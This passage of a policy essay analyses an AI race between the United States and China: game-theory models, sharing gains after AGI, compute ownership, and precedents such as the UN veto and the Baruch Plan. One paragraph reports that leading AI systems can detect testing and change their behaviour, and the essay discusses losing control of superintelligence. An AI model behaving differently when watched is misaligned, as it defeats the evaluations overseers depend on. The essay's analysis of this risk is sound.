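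*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests preparing to withstand a rival's lead instead of racing flat out to prevent it. The idea draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike stabilised the rivalry by making it less important who was ahead. If being ahead in AI also became less important, a state that fell behind would have less reason to attack.

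### Models of the race

The bargaining example assumes that power will shift. Models of an AI race try to explain why states would race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

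A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and bears the cost c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is larger, it is a coordination game. Both countries do best if both are careful, and neither then has a reason to change, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

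With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 18. If abundance multiplies both payoffs by ten, the line rises to 180, so a danger that once restrained the two countries may no longer do so. If the loser also shares in the abundance, so that the winner gets 1,000 and the loser 900, the line is 30. Greater wealth therefore encourages racing in this model unless the loser gets nearly as much of it as the winner, or the danger grows too.

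The report also models a race that continues in rounds until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if each country expects a long wait, because what it earns before AGI matters more. If each country must commit to one pace for the whole race, and a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, a country must also earn more during the wait by developing carefully than by accelerating alone. That seems doubtful while customers and investors reward companies for releasing stronger models first. But if each country can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does, and the wait is likely to be long enough, it is enough that both earn more during the wait by being careful than by both accelerating. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing.

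*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race in which a disaster can do more harm than winning is worth. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. It also assumes that a state that pauses to maximise safety runs no such risk but is less likely to win. The result also depends on the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser does as well as the winner, and on how much chance, rather than capability, decides who wins. The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states, with the harm from a disaster expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

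| | Cost above which neither abandons a joint pause | Cost above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, capability mostly decides** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner's advantage of 0.7, capability mostly decides** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Winner takes all, chance matters more** | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the thresholds, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Much of the disagreement over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma is therefore about how bad a disaster would be compared with how much the winner would gain.

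A clear lead could also cause the leader to pause while the weaker state races. This happens, for example, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, and disaster would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader is so likely to win that it prefers safety, while the weaker state has little chance unless it takes the risk. A large American lead might therefore make Washington more cautious and Beijing less so.

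Abundance can change the results of this model in either direction. If even the loser of the race would become very rich, the winner's advantage shrinks and a pause is easier to keep. But if the winner could outgrow everyone else or claim most of the solar system, the advantage stays close to 1. A greater prize also makes a given disaster look smaller by comparison, unless the disaster would destroy the prize too.

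The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that a moratorium based on self-interest may be closer than people assume. Its evidence includes opinion polls, open letters by researchers and President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety tests. The trend in government is less clear, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Triple Risk* finds that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. The model also leaves out elections and competing interests within each country, and its race ends as soon as one state succeeds. In reality the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which would carry a further risk of disaster.

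### Is there a race at all?

In a trust dilemma, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing can start the race itself. *Triple Risk* finds no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The paper cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who thinks people and companies associated with the United States have promoted almost all the talk of such a race. Some of them have a commercial interest in it. But if Beijing came to believe them, it might start racing.

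CNAS gives a less reassuring account. It describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mixture of aims and finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it is less central there than in Silicon Valley. The report warns that nobody may be able to tell exactly when a country has AGI, so either government would find it hard to know how far behind it was. It recommends regular talks with China, but also advises Washington to rehearse when it might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each of those precautions makes sense for a country that fears falling behind, but a Chinese official who read them could reasonably conclude that China should hurry.

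### Could AI make promises binding?

The commitment problem exists because no one can enforce a bargain between great powers. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay that credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, suggests that AI could enforce one. Rival governments would give control of weapons to an AI system that followed agreed rules indefinitely and punished any state that broke them. In the two-state example, such a system could hold B to its promise of 6% of later income, so A would no longer need to attack.

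The rivals would need a system that both could trust. The essay suggests that their AI systems could train a successor together, inspect each other's internal workings or keep the successor in joint custody. It compares this to the American states, which gave control of their armed forces to a federal government that could then restrain them all. The rivals' trust would not have to be absolute, because each side would only have to prefer the agreement to the alternative, which might be war or becoming hopelessly outgunned within months. Small agreements could come first and lead to larger ones.

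The essay acknowledges that the proposal is speculative. One side might secretly sabotage the shared system, and inspecting a model's workings doesn't reliably reveal how it will behave. *Triple Risk* reports that leading AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. That is a serious flaw in a system that would have to pass every test before taking control of the weapons, then follow the rules once no one could take the weapons back.

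If the agreement worked, it would create a stronger global institution than any that has existed, but fear and better enforcement would have produced it, not abundance. The agreement could also be unfair. According to the essay, its terms would reflect who held power when it was made, and leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

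One reader of *Freeing Thucydides* objects that as the stakes rise, the chance of losing may become intolerable before any agreement is ready, and the situation "ends in fire". The essay accepts that one state might gain a decisive advantage first. An AI system could enforce peace between the United States and China only if it could overpower either of them, and a state close to building such a system alone would have to share control of it just when it seemed about to win.

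## Would the gains be shared, and can rivals settle the shares in advance?

The argument from abundance works only if each major power expects a real share of the gains. At present, the United States has most of the equipment that would produce those gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

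### Who owns the machines?

China's position looks weaker still when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's computing power. Five American companies held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. AI income is also concentrated, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

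China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. But the United States does not control the whole supply chain. As Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

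The use of AI has spread much more widely than its ownership. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025) counts 1.2 billion users after three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Users can gain a great deal from a technology they don't own. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. But people need an income to benefit from cheap goods, and AI might take away their wages.

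UNDP nevertheless expects AI to widen the gaps between countries. About two in three people already use AI in some rich countries, compared with close to 5% in many poor ones. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI was starting an era of rising inequality between countries after 50 years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025). Using a model of the world economy, Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund similarly found in 2025 that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. They also found that better preparation and access in poor countries would probably not close the gap.

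### Why catching up might stop

Poor countries have a lot of labour and little equipment, so a new machine can raise output more there than in a country that already has many. This is one reason the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would end this advantage. If robots can do all the work, a factory no longer needs local workers, so a country with many underemployed people is no better a place to build one. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with.

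That would be bad for poor countries, but it would not by itself refute Drexler's argument. If two countries both became a thousand times richer, one that started with a tenth of the other's wealth would still have a tenth, but it would have 100 times what the richer country has today.

China also differs from the countries that worry UNDP. It has an enormous stock of capital and saves more than 40% of its national income, whereas the United States saves less than 20%. In an economy that grows by accumulating machines, the country that saves more pulls ahead, as long as its machines are equally good. China's main obstacle to a large share is therefore getting the best chips and AI systems, rather than the loss of cheap labour.

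Countries rich in natural resources could keep catching up for a while. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, by Trammell's estimate, and foreigners own much of developing countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation, but that some commentators dispute the argument. Human labour would keep some of its value if very rich people still wanted other people to teach, nurse or entertain them, and countries with many workers would then have something to sell.

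### Insurance between rivals

If one power might end up with almost everything, both could gain by agreeing to share before they know which it will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it built superintelligence first. They argue that each country might accept because a state values a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make such a promise.

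Drexler's model with logarithmic utility shows how much this insurance could be worth. Suppose each state has an even chance of winning a new total of K, and the loser is left with the 0.5 it has today. The certain amount c that would be just as good as this gamble satisfies

ln(c) = ½ ln(K) + ½ ln(0.5), so c = √(0.5K)

If K is 1,000, c is 22.4, or about 2% of the total. Any division that gives each side more than that is better for both than finding out who wins. If K is 1.5, c is 0.87, or about 58% of the total, and both cannot have 58%. (If the loser's 0.5 came out of the total instead of being additional to it, the figure would be 47%, and an equal split would be barely worthwhile.)

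In the 20% case, with K at 1,000, the weaker state would accept as little as 0.2% of the total and the stronger one as little as 22%. An 80–20 division gives both far more than that. But a state with linear utility would be indifferent between a certain 20% and a 20% chance of everything, apart from whatever it might keep if it lost. The same is true of a state that cares only about its share, not the amount.

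Abundance helps here because the winner's prize grows while the loser's stays at 0.5. If the loser could instead expect a tenth of the new economy and the winner nine tenths, each side would settle for a guaranteed 30% of the total, whatever its size. Insurance would still be worth having, but growth would not make it more attractive.

A deal might also slow the race. In RAND's model of the race to AGI, two countries that had agreed to share the benefits equally, and trusted each other to do so, would gain nothing by accelerating, so even a small risk from moving too fast would be a reason to be careful.

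### When one side is ahead

Moorhouse worked out the argument in a paper published by Forethought, a research organisation, in March 2026. In his example, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1. The terms that each side would accept depend on the odds:

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
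| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but an equal split suits both sides only if the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. The bottom rows also show how little the model resembles ordinary diplomacy. Each side starts with 10 units, so if China accepted 0.03% of 10,000, or 3 units, it would be agreeing to become much poorer than it is now. A real government would probably rather risk losing.

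The table also explains why Forethought thinks both sides should settle as early as possible. If the odds are even today, and news next year is equally likely to move them to 90% or 10%, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 98% to 60% either way. The side that is behind has the most reason to hurry. The leader may prefer to wait for a stronger position, but its rival can offer it better terms to settle now.

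The example assumes the two sides agree on their odds of winning. If each thinks it is the likely winner, their demands may add up to more than there is to divide. With K at 1,000 and a loser who keeps 0.5, an equal split satisfies both as long as neither puts its own chance above 91%. With K at 2.7, the limit is 59%. A larger expansion can therefore leave room for much more overconfidence, which counts in favour of the argument from abundance.

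America's present lead in chips could make officials in Washington overconfident. An official who believed that computing power decided the race might put the American chance of winning at 95% and consider an equal split too generous to China. Chinese officials could point to their country's factories, which install more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. Both sides could be right about their own strengths and still overrate their chances.

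### What would hold the winner to its promise?

Insurers pay because courts can make them. No court can make a great power keep a deal, and after it has won, its rival may be unable to punish it for breaking one. One reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of Moorhouse's paper, objects that powerful states have often broken their promises to weaker ones. In 1994, for example, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

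How much trust a deal needs depends on what each side gives up before the race ends. If both sides keep racing and promise only to share afterwards, a broken promise leaves the loser no worse off than having no deal, so even a small chance that the winner will share makes the deal worthwhile. But the race stays as dangerous as before unless each side trusts the other enough to race less hard. A state that must stop its own AI project in return for half of the total is certain to lose if the other side cheats. With K at 1,000 and an even chance of winning if it kept racing, it should stop only if it thinks the other side is at least 55% likely to share.

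One proposal from Forethought would avoid having a winner. The two powers would grow at the same pace, watch each other and retaliate against small violations before they became large ones. For this to work, each must be able to see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the long run. The paper compares the arrangement to nuclear arms control, but concedes that a state might secretly assemble the technology it needed to break away.

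Each state could also give an AI system the power to damage that state's economy or forces if its government broke the agreement. The other side would inspect the system to check that it worked. This would make promises more believable, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". Governments could also bind themselves to carry out threats, and two governments that committed themselves to incompatible threats could end up in a war that neither wanted.

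A more basic difficulty is that a deal to share the gains is hardest to enforce when the loser needs it most. A helpless loser would lose nearly everything without the deal, but would have no way to make the winner honor it. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence would not let one nuclear power disarm another, the loser would keep enough power to enforce at least part of the deal, but it would also need the deal less.

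### Terms that might look bad later

Governments would have to settle the terms before they understood what they were dividing, and might not know which resources would matter, how much they would want them or who would be governing their country by the time the gains arrived. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets. Most of them sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

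A shorter agreement would limit the damage from such mistakes. The two powers could divide only the resources they expected to use in the next 20 years and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign, because no one knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a fixed end date gives both sides a reason to race for a strong position in the next negotiation. A state that pulled far ahead in the first 20 years could then demand nearly everything, which the agreement was supposed to insure its rival against.

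The other safeguards in Moorhouse's paper include a limit on the fraction of future resources that anyone can sign away, and clauses that cancel an agreement if an AI system chosen in advance later judges it badly conceived. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) on a web forum, suggests taking the second idea further, so that the parties could agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people and AI systems to interpret them later. That would avoid locking in bad terms, but a state that had fallen behind would have to trust an interpretation made when its rival was strongest.

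Other replies in the same discussion reject the idea of dividing resources. One commenter proposes that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, with each country having some influence over its values. He fears that two separate powers spreading into space might threaten or fight each other, and thinks a joint system would also solve the problem of enforcement. Michael Dickens replies that if the two countries trusted each other enough to do that, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement that it was safe. Both proposals address a danger that dividing wealth would not remove, which is that governments could lose control of the AI that produces the wealth, making their shares worthless.

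### Who else would have to agree?

Private companies own most of the data centres whose output the American government would be promising to share. These companies could lobby against a treaty, challenge it in court or move new investment abroad. A president who signed the treaty would also need Congress to raise the money and later presidents to keep paying.

Taxing the companies could become harder just as their profits grew. Trammell argues that automated factories can go almost anywhere because they need no local workforce, and that faster growth would also let owners move their wealth faster. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes, the investor could leave the existing capital in place and put all new investment in the other country. At a 5% annual return, the investor would have twice as much capital in that country as in the high-tax one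 after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. The United States and China could prevent this by coordinating their taxes, but other countries would gain by undercutting them.

Companies could also promise to share their gains. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would commit to giving away part of its profits if they ever reached a very large fraction of world output. Companies, like states, have a reason to commit early, because the promise costs little while such profits look unlikely. A company is also easier to bind than a great power because a government can enforce its promise. But that government would have to want the money to go abroad, including to a rival.

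A bargain between two powers would leave out most of the world's people. Trammell expects redistribution between countries to become more valuable if poor countries stop catching up with rich ones, but calls hoping for it utopian. Taiwan and the Netherlands could insist on a place in the negotiations because chip production depends on them. Most poor countries have no such leverage and would depend on the generosity of rich countries or on competition between them.

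### Ways to make sharing credible

Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of the income, technology or access that AI produces. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide it into sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the proceeds. Their main concern is with poorer countries, but the same methods could be used between rivals. Between rivals, much depends on what the recipient would still have if the leader changed its mind:

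| What the leader shares | What the recipient keeps if the leader stops |
|---|---|
| Use of AI systems over the internet | Nothing |
| Downloadable AI models | The models it already has, but no newer ones |
| Chips | The chips it already has, until they wear out or become obsolete |
| Regular payments | The money it has already received |
| Shares in the leader's AI companies | A legal claim, which the leader could cancel |

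Cross-ownership comes closest to the insurance that Moorhouse has in mind. If investors in the United States and China each owned 30% of the other country's AI companies, the loser would already own 30% of the winner's companies when the race ended, without any new payment. The winner would have to confiscate property to escape the deal, which would alarm every other foreign investor. That might not stop it, since Western governments were willing to freeze Russia's reserves in 2022, and a country that produced most of the world's output would hardly need foreign investors. To try this, both governments would have to reverse their current restrictions on investment in each other's advanced technology.

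Staged transfers work only while the recipient has something to withhold in return. Suppose the leader pays its rival 30 units a year, and the rival could do 40 units of damage a year by cutting off minerals or closing its markets. The leader is better off paying. If the leader later makes its own substitutes and the rival can do only 10 units of damage, the leader has no reason to pay more than 10. Regular instalments limit how much either side can lose from a single violation, but they can't stop the rival's leverage from shrinking.

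A rival would gain more from shared computing power than from money, because it could use the chips to develop its own AI. That makes the gift harder to take back, but also more dangerous to the giver. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or intensify a race, and that leading states may refuse for strategic reasons. They recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for digital infrastructure and useful applications in poorer countries. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. These measures could do a lot for development, but they would not reassure a great power that feared losing everything.

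Sharing may be more useful for bringing other countries into an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that access to AI resources could persuade states without leading AI companies to join a safety treaty. Leading states might also support this, because it would win customers for their companies. The offer would be more persuasive if members also refused to trade AI products with countries that did not meet the treaty's standards. But a leading state could use its control over access to extract unrelated concessions, and Dennis and colleagues count coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing.

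Governments are already sharing AI for strategic reasons, though seldom to reassure a rival. Officials in the Trump administration have supported spreading American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. This makes more countries richer, but it also builds a bloc that excludes China. The clearest exception came in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. But American officials review the licences case by case and can refuse the next one, so China still has good reason to build its own chips.

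## How were the strongest international institutions created, and where did great powers stop them?

The fifth step in the argument from abundance is that states with less to fight over will accept stronger institutions. But great powers have created most of their strongest institutions just after major wars, when many of them were poor and exhausted. Even then, they kept the right to refuse decisions that affected their security.

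### The Concert of Europe and the League of Nations

Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815, after more than twenty years of war with France, to meet regularly to keep the peace. They admitted France three years later. This arrangement, known as the Concert of Europe, had no staff or votes and could not bind a member that disagreed. When Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right in 1820 to put down revolutions in other countries, Britain refused to take part. But leaders of the main powers met about thirty times over the century, and the powers fought no war against one another until 1854.

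The founders of the League of Nations went much further on paper after the First World War. In Article 10 of its founding treaty, members promised to protect one another's territory against attack. Article 16 committed them to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the treaty. But most decisions of the League's Council required every member present to agree, so a single government could block them.

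President Woodrow Wilson, the League's main sponsor, could not get the United States to join. He needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and many Republicans feared that Article 10 would draw the country into wars that Congress had not chosen. The unanimity rule would have let the United States block Council decisions, but would not have released it from its obligations under Article 10. In March 1920, a version of the treaty that weakened Article 10 fell seven votes short, partly because Wilson had told his supporters to reject it.

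Japan's army seized Manchuria, in northeastern China, in September 1931. A month later the League's Council voted 13–1 that Japan should withdraw, but Japan cast the only vote against, so the resolution had no legal force. Japan left the League after the Assembly condemned the occupation in 1933.

When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, it could not block the League's response. About fifty countries restricted trade with Italy. But they left out oil, which the Italian army badly needed, and Britain let Italian troopships keep using the Suez Canal. Britain and France did not want to drive Mussolini towards Hitler, and American companies could have kept selling Italy oil whatever the League did. Italy had conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions two months later. The members strong enough to stop Italy cared more about Germany, so a better voting rule would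 not have saved Ethiopia.

### Why the United Nations has a veto

American officials started planning the League's successor before the United States had entered the Second World War. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar describe how Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, began work on it in 1939. The work soon stalled, but resumed in 1942 with a committee that met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, the American draft had a small council with vetoes for the great powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

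The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China agreed on the outline of the UN in Washington in the autumn of 1944. Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill settled the voting rules at Yalta the following February, and 50 countries signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. To avoid Wilson's mistake, Roosevelt and Truman gave leading Republicans major roles in the negotiations. The State Department sent the draft to more than 1.25 million people. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

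The great powers were almost certain to get a veto in the UN Security Council. The four governments behind the first draft of the UN Charter could block any amendment to it, Congress insisted on an American veto, and Stalin demanded one too. The drafters also expected the Council to command troops, so without a veto, a majority could have ordered American or Soviet soldiers into a war their own government opposed.

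Many smaller countries objected to the veto at San Francisco. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report, recounts how Tom Connally, an American senator, answered them. He said they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also report, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft.

Other features of the Council were less certain. France got a permanent seat largely because Churchill wanted another European power there to balance American influence. The veto also came to cover much more than war. The Soviet Union, for example, often used it to block UN membership for countries it expected to side with the West.

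### What the Security Council can do on paper

No other world body has as much legal power over states as the Security Council. If nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member votes against, it can order every country to stop trading with an aggressor, and it can authorise war. Doyle explains in *A Global Constitution?* (2010) that these decisions bind all members, even those that voted against them, and override their other treaties. For example, an aviation treaty let Libya try the suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing in its own courts. The Council demanded that Libya hand them over, and the International Court of Justice held that the Council's resolution took priority over the treaty.

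This is pooled authority, meaning the power to make decisions that bind a state even when it votes against them. But it applies to only 188 of the UN's 193 members, because the other five can veto any such decision.

Under the Charter, each member was also to promise troops and bases to the Council, and the military chiefs of the five permanent members would direct the troops. The five could not agree on what each of them should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted equal forces from each, while the others wanted contributions that differed in kind but were comparable overall. The chiefs' joint committee was effectively defunct by 1948, and no country has signed one of the planned agreements.

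UN peacekeepers are troops that governments lend for one mission at a time and can withdraw. When the Security Council authorised large wars, in Korea in 1950 and against Iraq in 1990, American generals commanded most of the forces. The Council could act on Korea only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

Great powers have also resisted by refusing to pay. Under the Charter, two thirds of the General Assembly can set the UN's budget and bill every member for it. In the early 1960s, France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in Egypt and the Congo, although the International Court of Justice ruled that these were legitimate UN expenses. The United States tried to take away the Soviet vote in the Assembly. When that failed, it announced that it too could treat the budget as optional. According to Doyle, the Assembly then began setting budgets by consensus,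 which gave an informal veto to the eight countries that paid about three quarters of the total.

### How the permanent members have used the veto

SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026:

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of which since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
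| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia has since cast at least two more vetoes and China at least one. These totals also understate the veto's effect, because governments often drop a proposal when they expect it to be vetoed.

In the 1990s, when Russia was weak and no country could challenge the United States, the permanent members vetoed only ten draft resolutions, fewer than in any other decade. They cast 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years, according to Security Council Report. Vetoes have not become steadily rarer even though world income per person has more than quadrupled since 1950. This is only weak evidence against the argument that abundance would make great powers readier to accept common decisions, because a fourfold rise over 75 years falls far short of the expansion Drexler has in mind.

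Recent vetoes have protected allies as well as the permanent members' own interests. In June and September 2025, the United States vetoed resolutions on the war in Gaza that all fourteen other members supported. In April 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026) reports that the sponsors had repeatedly weakened the text, hoping that both countries would abstain. Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in September the two also vetoed an American draft, backed by eleven members, to extend the monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran.

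On 30 October 2026, the UN Security Council failed to extend its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims, although both the United States and Russia had proposed extensions. Russia vetoed the American draft, which would have kept the peacekeepers until April 2027 but endorsed Moroccan sovereignty, and only three members voted for the Russian draft, which would simply have extended the mission for a year (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The mission's mandate expired the next day. Gaston (2026), in *Beyond the Veto*, warns that the UN may lose its ability to monitor the ceasefire line while the dispute is unresolved.

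Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. The country that cast the veto has to face public criticism, but the Assembly cannot overturn it. Abolishing the veto power would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

The veto has probably helped to keep the great powers in the UN. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations, but no permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN. A council that could overrule the United States or China would have more formal power, but either country might leave.

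### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer. He based it on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee's advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb.

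The advisers thought inspections alone could not stop a state from secretly turning peaceful plants to military use. They proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous plants. Anyone else caught operating one would then obviously be breaking the rules.

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Baruch's speech. The authority would have:

- brought the world's uranium and thorium under its control;
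- managed every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and owned what the plants produced;
- had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives;
- licensed and inspected other uses of atomic energy, with free access for its inspectors;
- promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Baruch also made the plan tougher than the committee's report. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and no permanent member could have used its veto to protect them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the punishment could have included an atomic attack.

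The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. Without the veto, the United States and its friends could outvote it on whether it had broken the rules. The order of the stages was also unfair to it, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would have kept its bombs until later. Washington could have pulled out halfway, having learned valuable secrets and given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this option a "hidden U.S. veto".

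Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union seems to have expected an agreement on international control of atomic energy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 American officials had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviet Union wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible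 or even desirable. His bomb project had sped up after Hiroshima.

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Could any version have worked?

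Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Dropping Baruch's demand on the veto would probably not have led to an agreement. They note that the veto mattered little in practice, since the only real answer to a great power that broke the agreement would have been war.

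A fairer timetable would have addressed the Soviet complaint about the stages, but one side would still have had to take the first large risk. If the United States had disarmed early, it would have had to trust inspections in a secretive country. If it had disarmed late, Stalin would have had to stop his own project on an American promise.

Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers proposed a partial answer, which was to spread the authority's plants among countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. But a collapse would also have been very fast. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a plant from the authority could do it in a year or less.

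Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly treat the episode as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the view of Boudreaux and his co-authors that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. But Zaidi and Dafoe also stress how far the idea got. The American government officially proposed that an international body should run an entire industry in other countries, an idea almost nobody would have taken seriously before the war.

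The plan is also a partial test of whether shared plenty can bring rivals together. Many people in 1946 believed that atomic energy would provide cheap electricity and new medicines, and the authority was supposed to spread those benefits. That prospect did not overcome either side's fear of being at the other's mercy. But officials were far less sure of these gains than the argument from abundance requires.

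### How France and Germany came to share authority

Western Europe is the main case of former enemies giving shared institutions power over themselves. In May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority, so that neither could secretly arm against the other. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. Its nine-member High Authority made decisions by majority vote, taxed coal and steel companies, and could fine them.

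France gained secure access to German coal, which its steel mills needed, and a lasting say over the industries that had armed Germany. In return, it gave up controls on German industry that it would soon have lost anyway, because the Allies were gradually lifting them. West Germany got rid of the remaining controls and gained equal standing with its neighbours only a few years after its defeat. It had little sovereignty to give up, since the United States, Britain and France still occupied it.

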